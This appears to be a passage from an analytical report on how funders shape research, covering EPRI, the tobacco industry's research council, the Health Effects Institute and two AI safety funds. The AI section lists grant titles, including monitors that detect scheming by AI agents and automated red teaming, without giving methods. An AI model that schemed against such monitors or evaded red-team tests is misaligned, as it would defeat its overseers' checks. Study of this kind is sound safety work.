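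The menu also put pressure on EPRI to manage projects well. EPRI promised buyers results at an agreed cost and schedule, so staff had to watch contractors closely. Members could also check EPRI's estimates of demand, since a project that EPRI expected to have many users would not go ahead if nobody bought it.

The improvement in use is weaker evidence than it seems. EPRI stopped funding projects without committed users, so the share of results in use would probably have risen even if the remaining research was no better. Three to five years is also too short to judge work that may take decades. Rudman contrasted superconductors, which were still far from significant markets, with research on controlling the flow of power through transmission lines, which had a ten-year goal but produced useful technology along the way. Members could see the value of the transmission research much sooner.

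What a company pays also depends on how much money it has. A small cooperative may need a piece of research as urgently as a large utility but be unable to afford it. Charging smaller members less helps, though their decisions still affect a programme's budget less than those of larger members.

### Today's programmes and the common levy

EPRI still runs a version of this menu. Its *Distribution Area Quick Reference* sets out the rules for its research on local power networks. Members buy annual programmes, whole or in parts, at prices based on how much electricity they delivered the year before. They can also join supplemental projects, which deal with narrower problems and may have only one funder.

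Out of every $100,000 a member spends on annual programmes, $12,000 goes to a common programme called Technology Innovation and $63,000 supports the programmes the member bought. The other $25,000, about twice the common programme's share, goes into an account that the member can use for supplemental projects of its choice if it commits the money by the end of the year. Some members choose a version of the account in which they must match the money they use with an equal payment.

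The common programme is the closest thing EPRI has to unearmarked money. EPRI allocates it internally to longer-term, higher-risk research, with advice from senior managers at member companies. Every member that funds a research programme in a given year can use that year's results. Many of these results are also free to the public, according to *Transition Nexus*, EPRI's 2025 catalogue.

The levy doesn't guarantee that 12% of EPRI's research is long-term. The common programme also pays for briefings on current events, a directory of technology suppliers and trials with start-ups. EPRI takes the 12% from spending on annual programmes, not from extra money members put into supplemental projects. If a member spends $200,000 on annual programmes and adds $100,000 of new money for supplemental projects, its $24,000 levy is 8% of the total.

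Some free-riding is still possible. Annual projects often last several years, but a company can get a result at no further charge by paying only in the year EPRI releases it. Members can join until 31 December, and most results arrive near the end of the year. A company could let others pay for the early years and join when the report was due. In 1997 EPRI had made this harder for older work by requiring members to fund a project for three consecutive years, or promise to, before they got all its past results free.

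### One cooperative's portfolio in 2025

A filing with Kentucky's utility regulator includes the price list that EPRI gave East Kentucky Power Cooperative for 2025. The cooperative had 1,953 megawatts of coal-fired capacity, 1,679 megawatts of gas turbines and very little solar power. It was in the last year of a three-year commitment, with a minimum payment of $250,000 for research outside the nuclear programme. Its annual programmes were priced 15% below the posted prices.

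The list marks nine annual programmes as already funded, covering boilers, piping, plant chemistry, equipment management, plant management, water treatment, coal by-products, groundwater and sustainability. The cooperative had also funded six supplemental projects, including a group on reporting toxic emissions and another on making data centres' electricity use more flexible. It could still have bought some of the following programmes later in the year.

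| Programme not yet funded | Price to the cooperative |
|---|---|
| Gas turbine maintenance | $36,810 |
| Air quality, health and communities | $36,810 |
| Endangered and at-risk species | $64,452 |
| Power quality | $95,677 |
| Health and safety effects of electric and magnetic fields | $143,263 |
| Energy, environmental and climate policy | $288,003 |

Eight of the nine funded programmes concern electricity generation. The list doesn't give their prices, but every unfunded generation programme cost $36,810, so the eight probably cost about $294,000 together. About $35,000 of that would go to the common programme and $74,000 to the cooperative's own account. The common programme's share is slightly less than the price of one more generation programme.

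The cooperative's choices fit the idea that members buy research on problems they have to manage. It paid for work on water treatment and coal by-products but not for programmes on air pollution and health, endangered species or climate policy. One member's purchases can't establish a pattern, however. The cooperative hadn't bought either gas turbine programme, although it owned many turbines, so a limited budget may explain some of the gaps.

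EPRI's prices encourage members to buy broader packages. Bought separately, research on measuring and managing exposure to electric and magnetic fields cost $78,795, and studies of the health effects cost $85,958. Together they cost $143,263, so a member that wanted the exposure research could add the health studies for $64,468, a quarter less than their separate price. In other programmes, EPRI requires members to buy a common part. A member that wanted only the $37,440 project on climate risk also had to buy $37,440 of shared analysis.

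The effect of losing a member depends on how many others remain. EPRI's *Program 1*, which describes the power quality programme, estimates its 2025 funding at $2.5 million. EPRI gives the same estimate for gas turbine maintenance. If that programme's only income were fees at East Kentucky's price, it would need about 68 buyers, and losing one would cost it 1.5% of its budget. If the $2.5 million excludes the money that goes to the common programme and members' accounts, it would need about 108.

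A programme with few buyers is more vulnerable to losing one. If only ten members each paid $143,263 for the research on electric and magnetic fields, the programme would raise $1.4 million and lose a tenth of that when one left. EPRI could then raise the price for the other nine by 11%, at the risk of losing more of them, or do less research. Multi-year commitments like East Kentucky's make EPRI's total income more predictable, but the minimum payment applies to the cooperative's non-nuclear research as a whole, so it doesn't protect any one programme.

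### Compulsory charges and the Gas Research Institute

The article in Issues in Science and Technology proposed to remedy the industry's falling research spending by requiring every company that supplies or transports electricity or gas to invest in basic energy and environmental research. A charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise about $1 billion a year, more than twice what utilities spent on electricity research in 1996. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $3.30.

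Companies could choose where to invest, including at EPRI, as long as the research met criteria set by law. Those that didn't want to choose could pay into a fund for government research programmes. The charge would stop companies from saving money by letting rivals pay, but the legal criteria would have to keep them from choosing only short-term work. The article also supported a proposed tax credit of at least 20% for companies that funded research consortia, provided the results were public.

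According to the article, the charge would probably displace little existing research, because it would pay for work that companies were unlikely to do themselves. But a company could count money it already gave to EPRI toward its required investment if the projects qualified. A company that had to invest $5 million and was already spending $3 million on eligible research would need to add only $2 million.

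The gas industry already had a compulsory charge. A surcharge on interstate gas shipments, approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, funded the Gas Research Institute, and the customers who paid it could not direct the money to particular projects. Even so, according to the National Academies account, by 1997 the institute, like EPRI, had a shrinking budget and was under pressure to meet its clients' short-term needs. It too had moved from setting research goals centrally to building its programme around what clients currently wanted. Since the gas industry had also been deregulated, this is further evidence that competition, and not just EPRI's menu, made research more short-term.

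The commission agreed in 1998 to phase out the surcharge, which ended in 2004. In 2000 the Gas Research Institute merged with the Institute of Gas Technology to form what is now GTI Energy. GTI Energy relies on research contracts and voluntary funding, and works with EPRI on low-carbon fuels. The surcharge had protected the Gas Research Institute from losing its funders one at a time, but left it dependent on a single regulator's approval.

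## Industry-funded health research: the tobacco council and the Health Effects Institute

EPRI's members bought research they expected to use, whereas companies that fund research into the harm their own products do may lose money if it succeeds. US cigarette makers ran one such fund, the Council for Tobacco Research, from the 1950s to the 1990s. Vehicle makers still share the cost of another, the Health Effects Institute, with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Both relied on scientific committees to judge proposals, but the council was later used as evidence in a fraud case, while the institute's work has helped to justify limits on its sponsors' products.

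### The council and its advisory board

In January 1954, after experiments had shown that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice, most of the large US cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for research on smoking and health. They set up a joint committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, and shared its costs roughly in proportion to their cigarette sales. Outside academics on its Scientific Advisory Board judged grant applications. The council promised grantees "complete scientific freedom", according to a statement quoted in *Council for Tobacco Research* on SourceWatch, an advocacy wiki hostile to the industry.

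Harmon McAllister joined the council's staff in 1983 and became its scientific director in 1991. He described how the council awarded grants in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his written testimony for the tobacco companies in a federal lawsuit. Board members rated each application, and the scientific director used their ratings and advice to decide which to fund and for how much. McAllister had never worked for a tobacco company, but he was still a paid consultant to the council when he testified.

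Universities accepted the council's money. The University of Minnesota, for example, had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council since 1956, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* (1998).

These rules kept the companies out of individual grant decisions, but the companies had chosen the people who made those decisions. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished mouse geneticist who believed that heredity largely determined who got cancer, so he needed no instruction to prefer research on inherited susceptibility to research on smoke.

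### Projects chosen with lawyers

The council also had a separate funding channel called special projects. *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson showed leading industry lawyers had used this channel in the 1970s and 1980s to pay scores of scientists and research organisations. The lawyers bypassed the advisory board and favoured scientists whose work might help the tobacco companies in court.

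*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) analyzed the same company's papers and other industry documents, and concluded that scientific merit had played little part in the choice of projects. Using lawyers also helped the companies keep the work secret, because they could claim the documents were confidential legal advice. The Minnesota Daily reported that some of the critics' evidence came from 22,000 documents the industry had protected this way.

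The special projects amounted to tight earmarks, since the donors' lawyers picked the topic and the grantee. They also carried the council's name, so a judge or politician who heard about one might have assumed the advisory board had approved it.

The US government sued the companies and their trade organisations in 1999 under a law against organised fraud. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that they had devised a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. She treated the special projects, and several special accounts that the lawyers controlled, as joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed. Higher courts upheld part of her decision and vacated part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

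The judge also found that various defendants had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" over about fifty years (quoted in the blog post *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco*, 2009). This finding covers the companies' own laboratories as well as the council, so it doesn't establish how often the council interfered with its grantees. At least one grantee, Freddy Homburger, complained of interference. He exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke for the council in the 1970s and later said that its representatives had pressed him not to call the animals' growths cancer.

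### Whether the reviewed grants changed the subject

The advisory board's own grants are harder to judge. The companies' lawyers had McAllister testify about grantees whose work the Surgeon General had cited, and about published papers that linked smoking to disease or addiction. If the council had funded only scientists who would defend cigarettes, there should have been few such papers.

Research can draw attention away from smoking without reaching a false conclusion. A study of how proteins control cell division may be excellent and still reveal nothing about cigarettes. After the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, the most useful research for smokers was probably on addiction, cigarette design and ways to quit. But the tobacco companies gained from any research programme that let them claim the causes of cancer were still unknown.

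Most grantees did not share the companies' public position. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists who had received council money in 1989, nearly all who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The council could therefore fund scientists who accepted that smoking was harmful, as long as their projects were about something else.

Under the definition of selection bias used here, the council's grants should be compared with its stated purpose, research on tobacco and health. Grants for general biology depart from that purpose even if the science is good. McAllister's account suggests a way to measure the departure, because the council kept files on both rejected and funded applications. Independent reviewers could score both groups for quality without knowing which were funded, then check whether proposals about smoking had needed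 higher scores to succeed. This would still miss researchers who never applied because they didn't expect the council to fund work on smoking.

### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it if researchers use different methods and the system rewards merit.

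"Experimentation by Industrial Selection" uses the historical example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers tested whether the drugs reduced extra beats in people who had had heart attacks, and found that they did. Others wanted to know whether the patients lived longer. The manufacturers had good reason to support the first group, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely. A large trial reported in 1991 then found that 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

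Each researcher in the model honestly uses a method that makes the company's product look better or worse. In each round, researchers publish their results and revise their beliefs in light of everyone else's. The company funds those whose methods tend to favour its product, which lets them run more studies. When a researcher leaves the field, the replacement tends to copy the methods of productive colleagues, so the favoured methods spread even among researchers the company has never paid.

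This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the changes in belief. Twenty researchers study a harmful product. Ten use a short laboratory test that finds harm in 20% of studies, and ten follow users for years and find harm in 80%. At first, each researcher completes one study a year. The company then pays the laboratory researchers enough to complete three a year each. Later, four researchers from each group retire, and universities hire eight replacements in proportion to each method's published output, so six use the laboratory test and two run long studies. The company also funds the new laboratory researchers.

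| Stage | Laboratory studies a year | Long studies a year | Studies finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Company funds laboratory researchers | 30 | 10 | 35% |
| After retirements and hiring | 36 | 8 | 31% |

The share of studies finding harm falls from 50% to 31%, although neither method has changed and nobody has hidden a result. If the hiring pattern continues, the long studies will gradually disappear and the share will approach 20%.

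Public money does not necessarily correct this. Suppose a government agency pays for another 20 studies at the second stage. It ranks the researchers by publication count and gives the top ten two studies each. All ten use the laboratory test, because the company has already made those researchers more productive. The share of studies finding harm then falls from 35% to 30%. If the agency had split the 20 studies equally between the methods, the share would have risen to 40%. Holman and Bruner likewise conclude that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with additional restrictions.

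The model shows that this can happen, not that it is common. The company has to know in advance which methods favour it, though it could often learn this from past publications. An AI company could, for example, look up which testing teams rarely report dangerous behaviour. Researchers also have to keep treating both methods as credible. If they noticed that the laboratory test missed most of the harm, they would give its results less weight, and the company would gain less by paying for more of them.

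### Sponsors, results and topics

Most of the evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 systematic review by Cochrane of 75 studies of industry funding, which together covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent trials found that a treatment worked, about 76% of sponsored trials would.

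Lower trial quality does not seem to explain the difference, at least on the usual measures. The review found no clear difference in how sponsored and other trials assigned patients to treatments, and sponsored trials were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. This fits Holman and Bruner's account, in which the bias comes from the choice of method rather than careless work. But the difference could also arise because companies mainly sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

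The evidence on harms is less clear. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (2013) reported that an earlier version of the review, of 48 papers, found sponsored studies less likely to report harm. The 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to confirm this. The 2013 article also reported that much less was known about how industry money affects basic science, so the percentages for drug trials may not apply to laboratory research.

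*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* later found a similar pattern in 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry and still did so in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are not typical, because journals and readers may pay more attention to successful treatments.

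The difference can be larger in other fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and juice. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

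These comparisons cover only studies that were carried out. In a 2018 scoping review, Alice Fabbri and colleagues examined 36 articles on industry's influence over the choice of research topics. Nineteen compared topics by source of funding and showed that industry tended to favour work on products and activities that companies could sell. The other 17 drew on internal industry documents and described how companies had reshaped whole fields by supporting topics that helped their legal and political positions. Articles based on leaked or court-released documents mostly concern industries that got into trouble, so they are a poor guide to how often companies do this.

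### How the Health Effects Institute separates its decisions

EPA and the American car industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle emissions, fuels and other air pollution. It "typically receives balanced funding" from EPA and the worldwide vehicle industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. A manufacturer gains if a study finds little harm, while a regulator may gain if a study justifies its rules. Each therefore has a reason to watch for bias towards the other, but balanced funding does not help with questions that both would rather leave unstudied.

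Splitting the cost also limits what one company can achieve by leaving. If a carmaker supplied a fifth of the industry's half, its departure would remove a tenth of the institute's shared income. A company that supplied a fifth of the council's money could have withdrawn that entire fifth.

The decisions on a study go through several groups. A federal grant record published by HigherGov describes the process:

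- The institute writes a five-year plan after consulting EPA, its industry sponsors and others, and issues calls for proposals on the plan's topics.
- Outside scientists evaluate the proposals, and the research committee selects studies and later oversees them.
- The board of directors reviews the selection process and gives final approval.
- A separate review committee examines each finished report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

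The review committee is separate from the people who choose the studies because they have a reason to defend their choices. Its commentary appears with the report, so readers see the criticism along with the result. The institute makes results as freely available as it can and publishes a report on every study it funds, whatever the outcome, so sponsors can dispute a finding they dislike but cannot suppress it.

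The sponsors keep some influence over topics through the five-year plan. Other public and private organisations can also pay for special projects or research programmes of their own choosing. These are not necessarily like the tobacco council's special projects, despite the shared name. The main risk is that a donor might choose the researchers as well as the subject. The institute can prevent this by having its ordinary committees choose the researchers.

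Some of the Health Effects Institute's recent findings are unlikely to have pleased vehicle or oil companies. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic congestion had done little. Another study, led by Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto, found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. The institute chose these examples for its own report, so they show that it publishes unwelcome results but not how common such results are.

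### Rechecking the Six Cities and Cancer Society studies

The best-known test of the institute's independence concerned two studies it had not commissioned. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, published in 1995, used American Cancer Society records on about 552,000 adults in 151 metropolitan areas. It found death rates 17% higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

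The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set stricter limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis, and the institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

The team first checked samples of the data against the original records and tried to reproduce the published results. It found differences in death rates of 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the Cancer Society study, almost the same as the original figures. It then tested whether something else could explain these differences by adding variables such as income, climate and other pollutants, trying different statistical models, and allowing for similarities between neighbouring cities.

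The link between fine particles and deaths held up in most of these tests, but it was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also strongly linked to deaths, and adjusting for it reduced the estimated effect of fine particles. The institute published all these findings in 2000.

The vehicle industry helped pay for a reanalysis that supported tighter regulation, which is good evidence that the industry could not control the outcome. But EPA also paid, and it had based an important rule on the original studies, so the result suited one of the two main sponsors. A finding that the studies were wrong would have tested the institute's independence from EPA. The reanalysis is also weak evidence about the choice of topics, because the original researchers had chosen the question years earlier.

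### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 EPA awarded the institute $15 million for the five years to August 2030, or $3 million a year if spent evenly. The money supports the environment and health part of the institute's plan, so it is softly earmarked on the Grand Bargain's scale. The institute expected to fund four to eight studies from each annual call, or 20 to 40 over the five years.

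The award came while the government was trying to shrink EPA. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by 54%, to $4.16 billion (EPA, 2025). Congress evidently refused most of the cut. In the *Environmental Protection Agency* chapter of its 2027 budget, the White House requests $4.2 billion and describes this as $4.6 billion less than the 2026 level, which puts the 2026 budget at about $8.8 billion. EPA has committed the full $15 million, which gives the institute more security than a yearly payment would, although the agency cancelled hundreds of other grants in 2025.

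The EPA grant came from the agency's air office, which writes the rules on vehicle emissions, two months after EPA announced it would close its separate research office. The air office has a more direct interest in the findings than a research office would, whether an administration wants stricter rules or weaker ones.

If EPA stopped paying, the institute could maintain equal funding from government and industry only by refusing the vehicle makers' money as well. If it continued to accept their money, it would survive but would depend mainly on the industry whose products it studies.

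### What the firewall leaves open

The institute's rules address different parts of the problem that Holman and Bruner describe. The right-hand column below applies their reasoning to the institute and is not a finding about its grants.

| Feature | What it prevents | What could still bias the research |
|---|---|---|
| Research committee chooses the studies | Sponsors picking researchers whose methods suit them | Applicants with strong records built on industry money elsewhere |
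| EPA and industry pay for the same programme | A separate channel for industry's favourites | Topics that both sponsors avoid |
| Separate review committee | Claims that go beyond a study's evidence | Studies that nobody proposed or funded |
| Publication of all results | Suppression of unwelcome findings | A one-sided mix of methods, all published |

The committee's control over selection should help most, because the bias in the model begins when a company chooses whom to support. But competition on merit can bring the bias back, as it did when the public agency rewarded publications that the company had paid for.

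A research committee could reduce this risk by judging the proposed method before it sees the applicant's publication record. It could also check the mix of methods across all its grants and reserve money for the methods best able to detect harm. Dividing money equally between methods, as in the illustration, is too crude because it would also fund methods that don't work. The committee has to decide which measurements matter. For the heart drugs, that meant requiring trials to count deaths, even though these trials needed more patients and took longer than trials that counted heartbeats.

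## Two AI safety research funds that take money from AI companies

Safety research that makes models more reliable is worth money to AI companies, as better equipment was to EPRI's members, but a test showing that a model is dangerous can delay its sale. Two funds pay outside researchers partly with these companies' money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the AI Safety Fund. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, leads the Alignment Project. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have contributed to both.

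### The AI Safety Fund's first grants

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund. The donors were Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the McGovern and Packard foundations, though Packard had not yet formally committed its share, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives only a total, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the companies.

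The fund's main purpose was to develop new ways to evaluate and red team AI models. Red teaming means deliberately probing a model for dangerous capabilities. The companies had their own reason to pay for this, because they had promised the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Forum presented the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

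The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund with help from an advisory committee. The committee was to include independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. This arrangement only partly separated the companies from the grantmaking, because their staff could advise on it.

Meridian made the first grants in April 2024 without an open call. It invited researchers working on evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund limited its support to research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. That rule excludes pure theory, experiments on small models, and research on models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. A round without open applications is hard to check for selection bias, because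 there are no rejected proposals to compare with the funded ones.

### The second round and its topics

In late 2024 the fund issued open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which drew more than 100 proposals. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees, who had received over $5 million in total, an average of roughly $460,000 each. The table is based on the project titles in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and its last column is a judgement based on those titles.

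| Grantee | Subject | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks | Testing |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Testing |
| SecureBio | AI agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Testing |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, probably with industrial control systems | Testing |
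| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work by people with and without AI tools | Testing |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from agents that can use computers | Testing |
| FAR.AI | The gap between language models' safety and their attackers | Testing |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Safeguard |
| California Institute of Technology | Detection of protein-based biological threats | Safeguard |
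| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Safeguard |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents | Study of behaviour |

Seven of the 11 projects mainly test or measure something, which the donors said in 2023 they wanted. Three develop safeguards, and in 2024 the fund had named mitigations as one of three priorities for its open calls. No title mentions synthetic content, perhaps because the proposals on it were weak. On this evidence, the grants match the fund's stated criteria well, so they show little selection bias as defined here. But the companies helped set those criteria, and any influence they had over topics would have come at that stage.

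An outside list of priorities gives a different picture. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, from the ARM Fund, which makes its own grants for AI safety research, names three areas that it believes companies largely neglect:

- mechanistic interpretability on small models, which means working out what the parts of a neural network compute
- adversarial robustness, or how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail
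- the theory of alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend

FAR.AI's project seems to fit the second area, and no title clearly fits either of the other two areas. The ARM Fund has an interest in showing that industry money leaves gaps, since it seeks donations to fill them.

Eleven projects are too few to show much. If each grant by a neutral funder independently had a one-in-five chance of going to interpretability or theory, none of the 11 would go to them about 9% of the time. With a one-in-ten chance, that rises to 31%. The wording of the calls is better evidence than the count, because a theorist had nothing obvious to apply for. To find out whether the reviewers added bias of their own, someone would need to compare the funded proposals with the 90 or so that failed.

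### The Forum takes over the fund

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund itself. The donors don't appear to have sought this change, but it removed the outside administrator between them and the grantees. Applications for the second round had closed in January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The winners were announced six months after Meridian said it was closing. That announcement mentions only a "rigorous review process" and doesn't say who made the final decisions.

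The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. If the total was close to $10 million, subtracting the second round leaves less than $5 million, and the first round's spending must also be subtracted from that. A few small, well-defined projects may be the best use of such a sum. Company staff also see problems that outsiders can't, so they may be good at finding bottlenecks.

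A bottleneck for a company may not be one for the public. A company waiting to release a model may most want a cheaper test for biological risks, while the public may benefit more from a study of what current tests miss. Both projects would fit the plan. To address this, the Forum could let its members propose topics and have an outside committee choose among them, as the Health Effects Institute does with its studies.

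### Who gives what to the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million and a coalition of governments, companies, philanthropists and investors. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and four other new partners joined, and the total rose to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) was about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million.

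| Contributor | Contribution | Known limit on its use |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, through AISI | Grants and its researchers' time | AISI's standard grant terms |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | None announced |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | None announced |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | Computing only |
| Anthropic | Computing, amount not announced | Computing only |
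| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Up to $1 million | Canadian research |
| Private investors | Venture capital | Companies that give up a share of their equity |

The AWS figure comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* reports that Microsoft has not said how much it is contributing. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* and Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* report that Anthropic is providing computing resources. The other backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Australian AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders.

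Canada's contribution is openly earmarked. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes it as money "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". It paid for four projects at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year totals $660,000, so at the same rate the rest of the promised $1 million would cover a second year for only two of the four projects.

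This earmark probably does little harm. Canada's $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, is about 2% of the total, and a fund that ignored nationality might well have spent that much in a country with so many AI researchers. The four projects also cover varied topics. One uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, and another studies whether retraining can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release. A third generates data from simulated particle physics to test theories of how models learn, and the fourth estimates the probability of failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing.

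### A common application with several funders

In some respects the Alignment Project resembles a group of separate funds with a common application form. Only some funders accept proposals from for-profit companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Other funders may set their own grant terms, according to AISI's *How to apply*.

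*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a two-stage selection process. AISI's researchers, called research sponsors, first judge short proposals, which must meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether the results can be acted on, and whether the team can deliver. Sponsors then help shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A separate panel reviews the full applications, and a selection board decides. The sponsors do not sit on the panel, because they might favour projects they had helped write.

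The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, and 60 of those received grants. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, when AISI's own staff read the short proposals. The timetable allowed them one week, and such a short review may have favoured subjects that the sponsors already knew.

The rules also could let donors influence which proposals are funded. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Whether this changes the outcome depends on which proposals a funder picks. Suppose the panel ranks ten proposals, there is money for six, and one funder is paying for two of the six. If that funder picks the second and fifth, the others can pay for the first, third, fourth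 and sixth, so the top six are still funded. If it picks the eighth and ninth, the others can pay only for the top four, and the fifth and sixth get nothing.

### Whether OpenAI's money influenced the selection

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its funding does not "influence the existing process". It describes the grant as a way to fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted in the current round. The timing supports this, since full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI planned to decide in November, three months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. At least one grant was public before that announcement. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) announced the institute's award ten days earlier.

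If the £27 million went entirely to the 60 grants, they average £450,000 each, and OpenAI's money would pay for about 12. If those were the next 12 on the panel's list, OpenAI had no direct influence on the choice. But the rules would also have let OpenAI score the remaining shortlisted proposals itself and pick 12 that it liked. OpenAI's statement implies that it did not do so. AISI could show which happened by publishing which funder paid for each project and where the panel had ranked it.

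A donor can also influence a fund by shaping which research its call for proposals covers. OpenAI is unlikely to have done this as a donor here, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its research priorities seven months before OpenAI joined, but Anthropic and AWS were in the coalition from the start. AISI explains in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. It gives more detail on some areas because its own teams or collaborators have worked on them, such as scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. It also refers applicants to research lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research for ideas.

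The companies probably have more influence here through their ideas than through their money. Google DeepMind's list is on the page even though its parent company is not among the donors. Companies have published so much alignment research that any call for proposals on the subject will draw on their work, whoever funds it.

The project's seven advisers may also affect its scope, because AISI says they will guide its direction and research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Kolter was already an adviser when the project began, so OpenAI's donation did not buy him the position. A third adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which received one of the first grants. The advisers' ties to grantees deserve as much attention as their ties to donors, even though the published rules do not give advisers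 a vote on individual grants and require reviewers to take conflicts of interest into account.

The companies also have less reason to distort this call than the tobacco companies had to distort their council's research. The Alignment Project looks for ways to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions, and a company could use such methods in its products. When the government launched the project, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. The more likely bias is towards problems whose solutions help sell AI, and away from questions such as whether a company's safety claims are true. AISI accepts non-technical proposals and studies of new threats, however, so its call does not rule out such questions.

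### How computing and model access steer research

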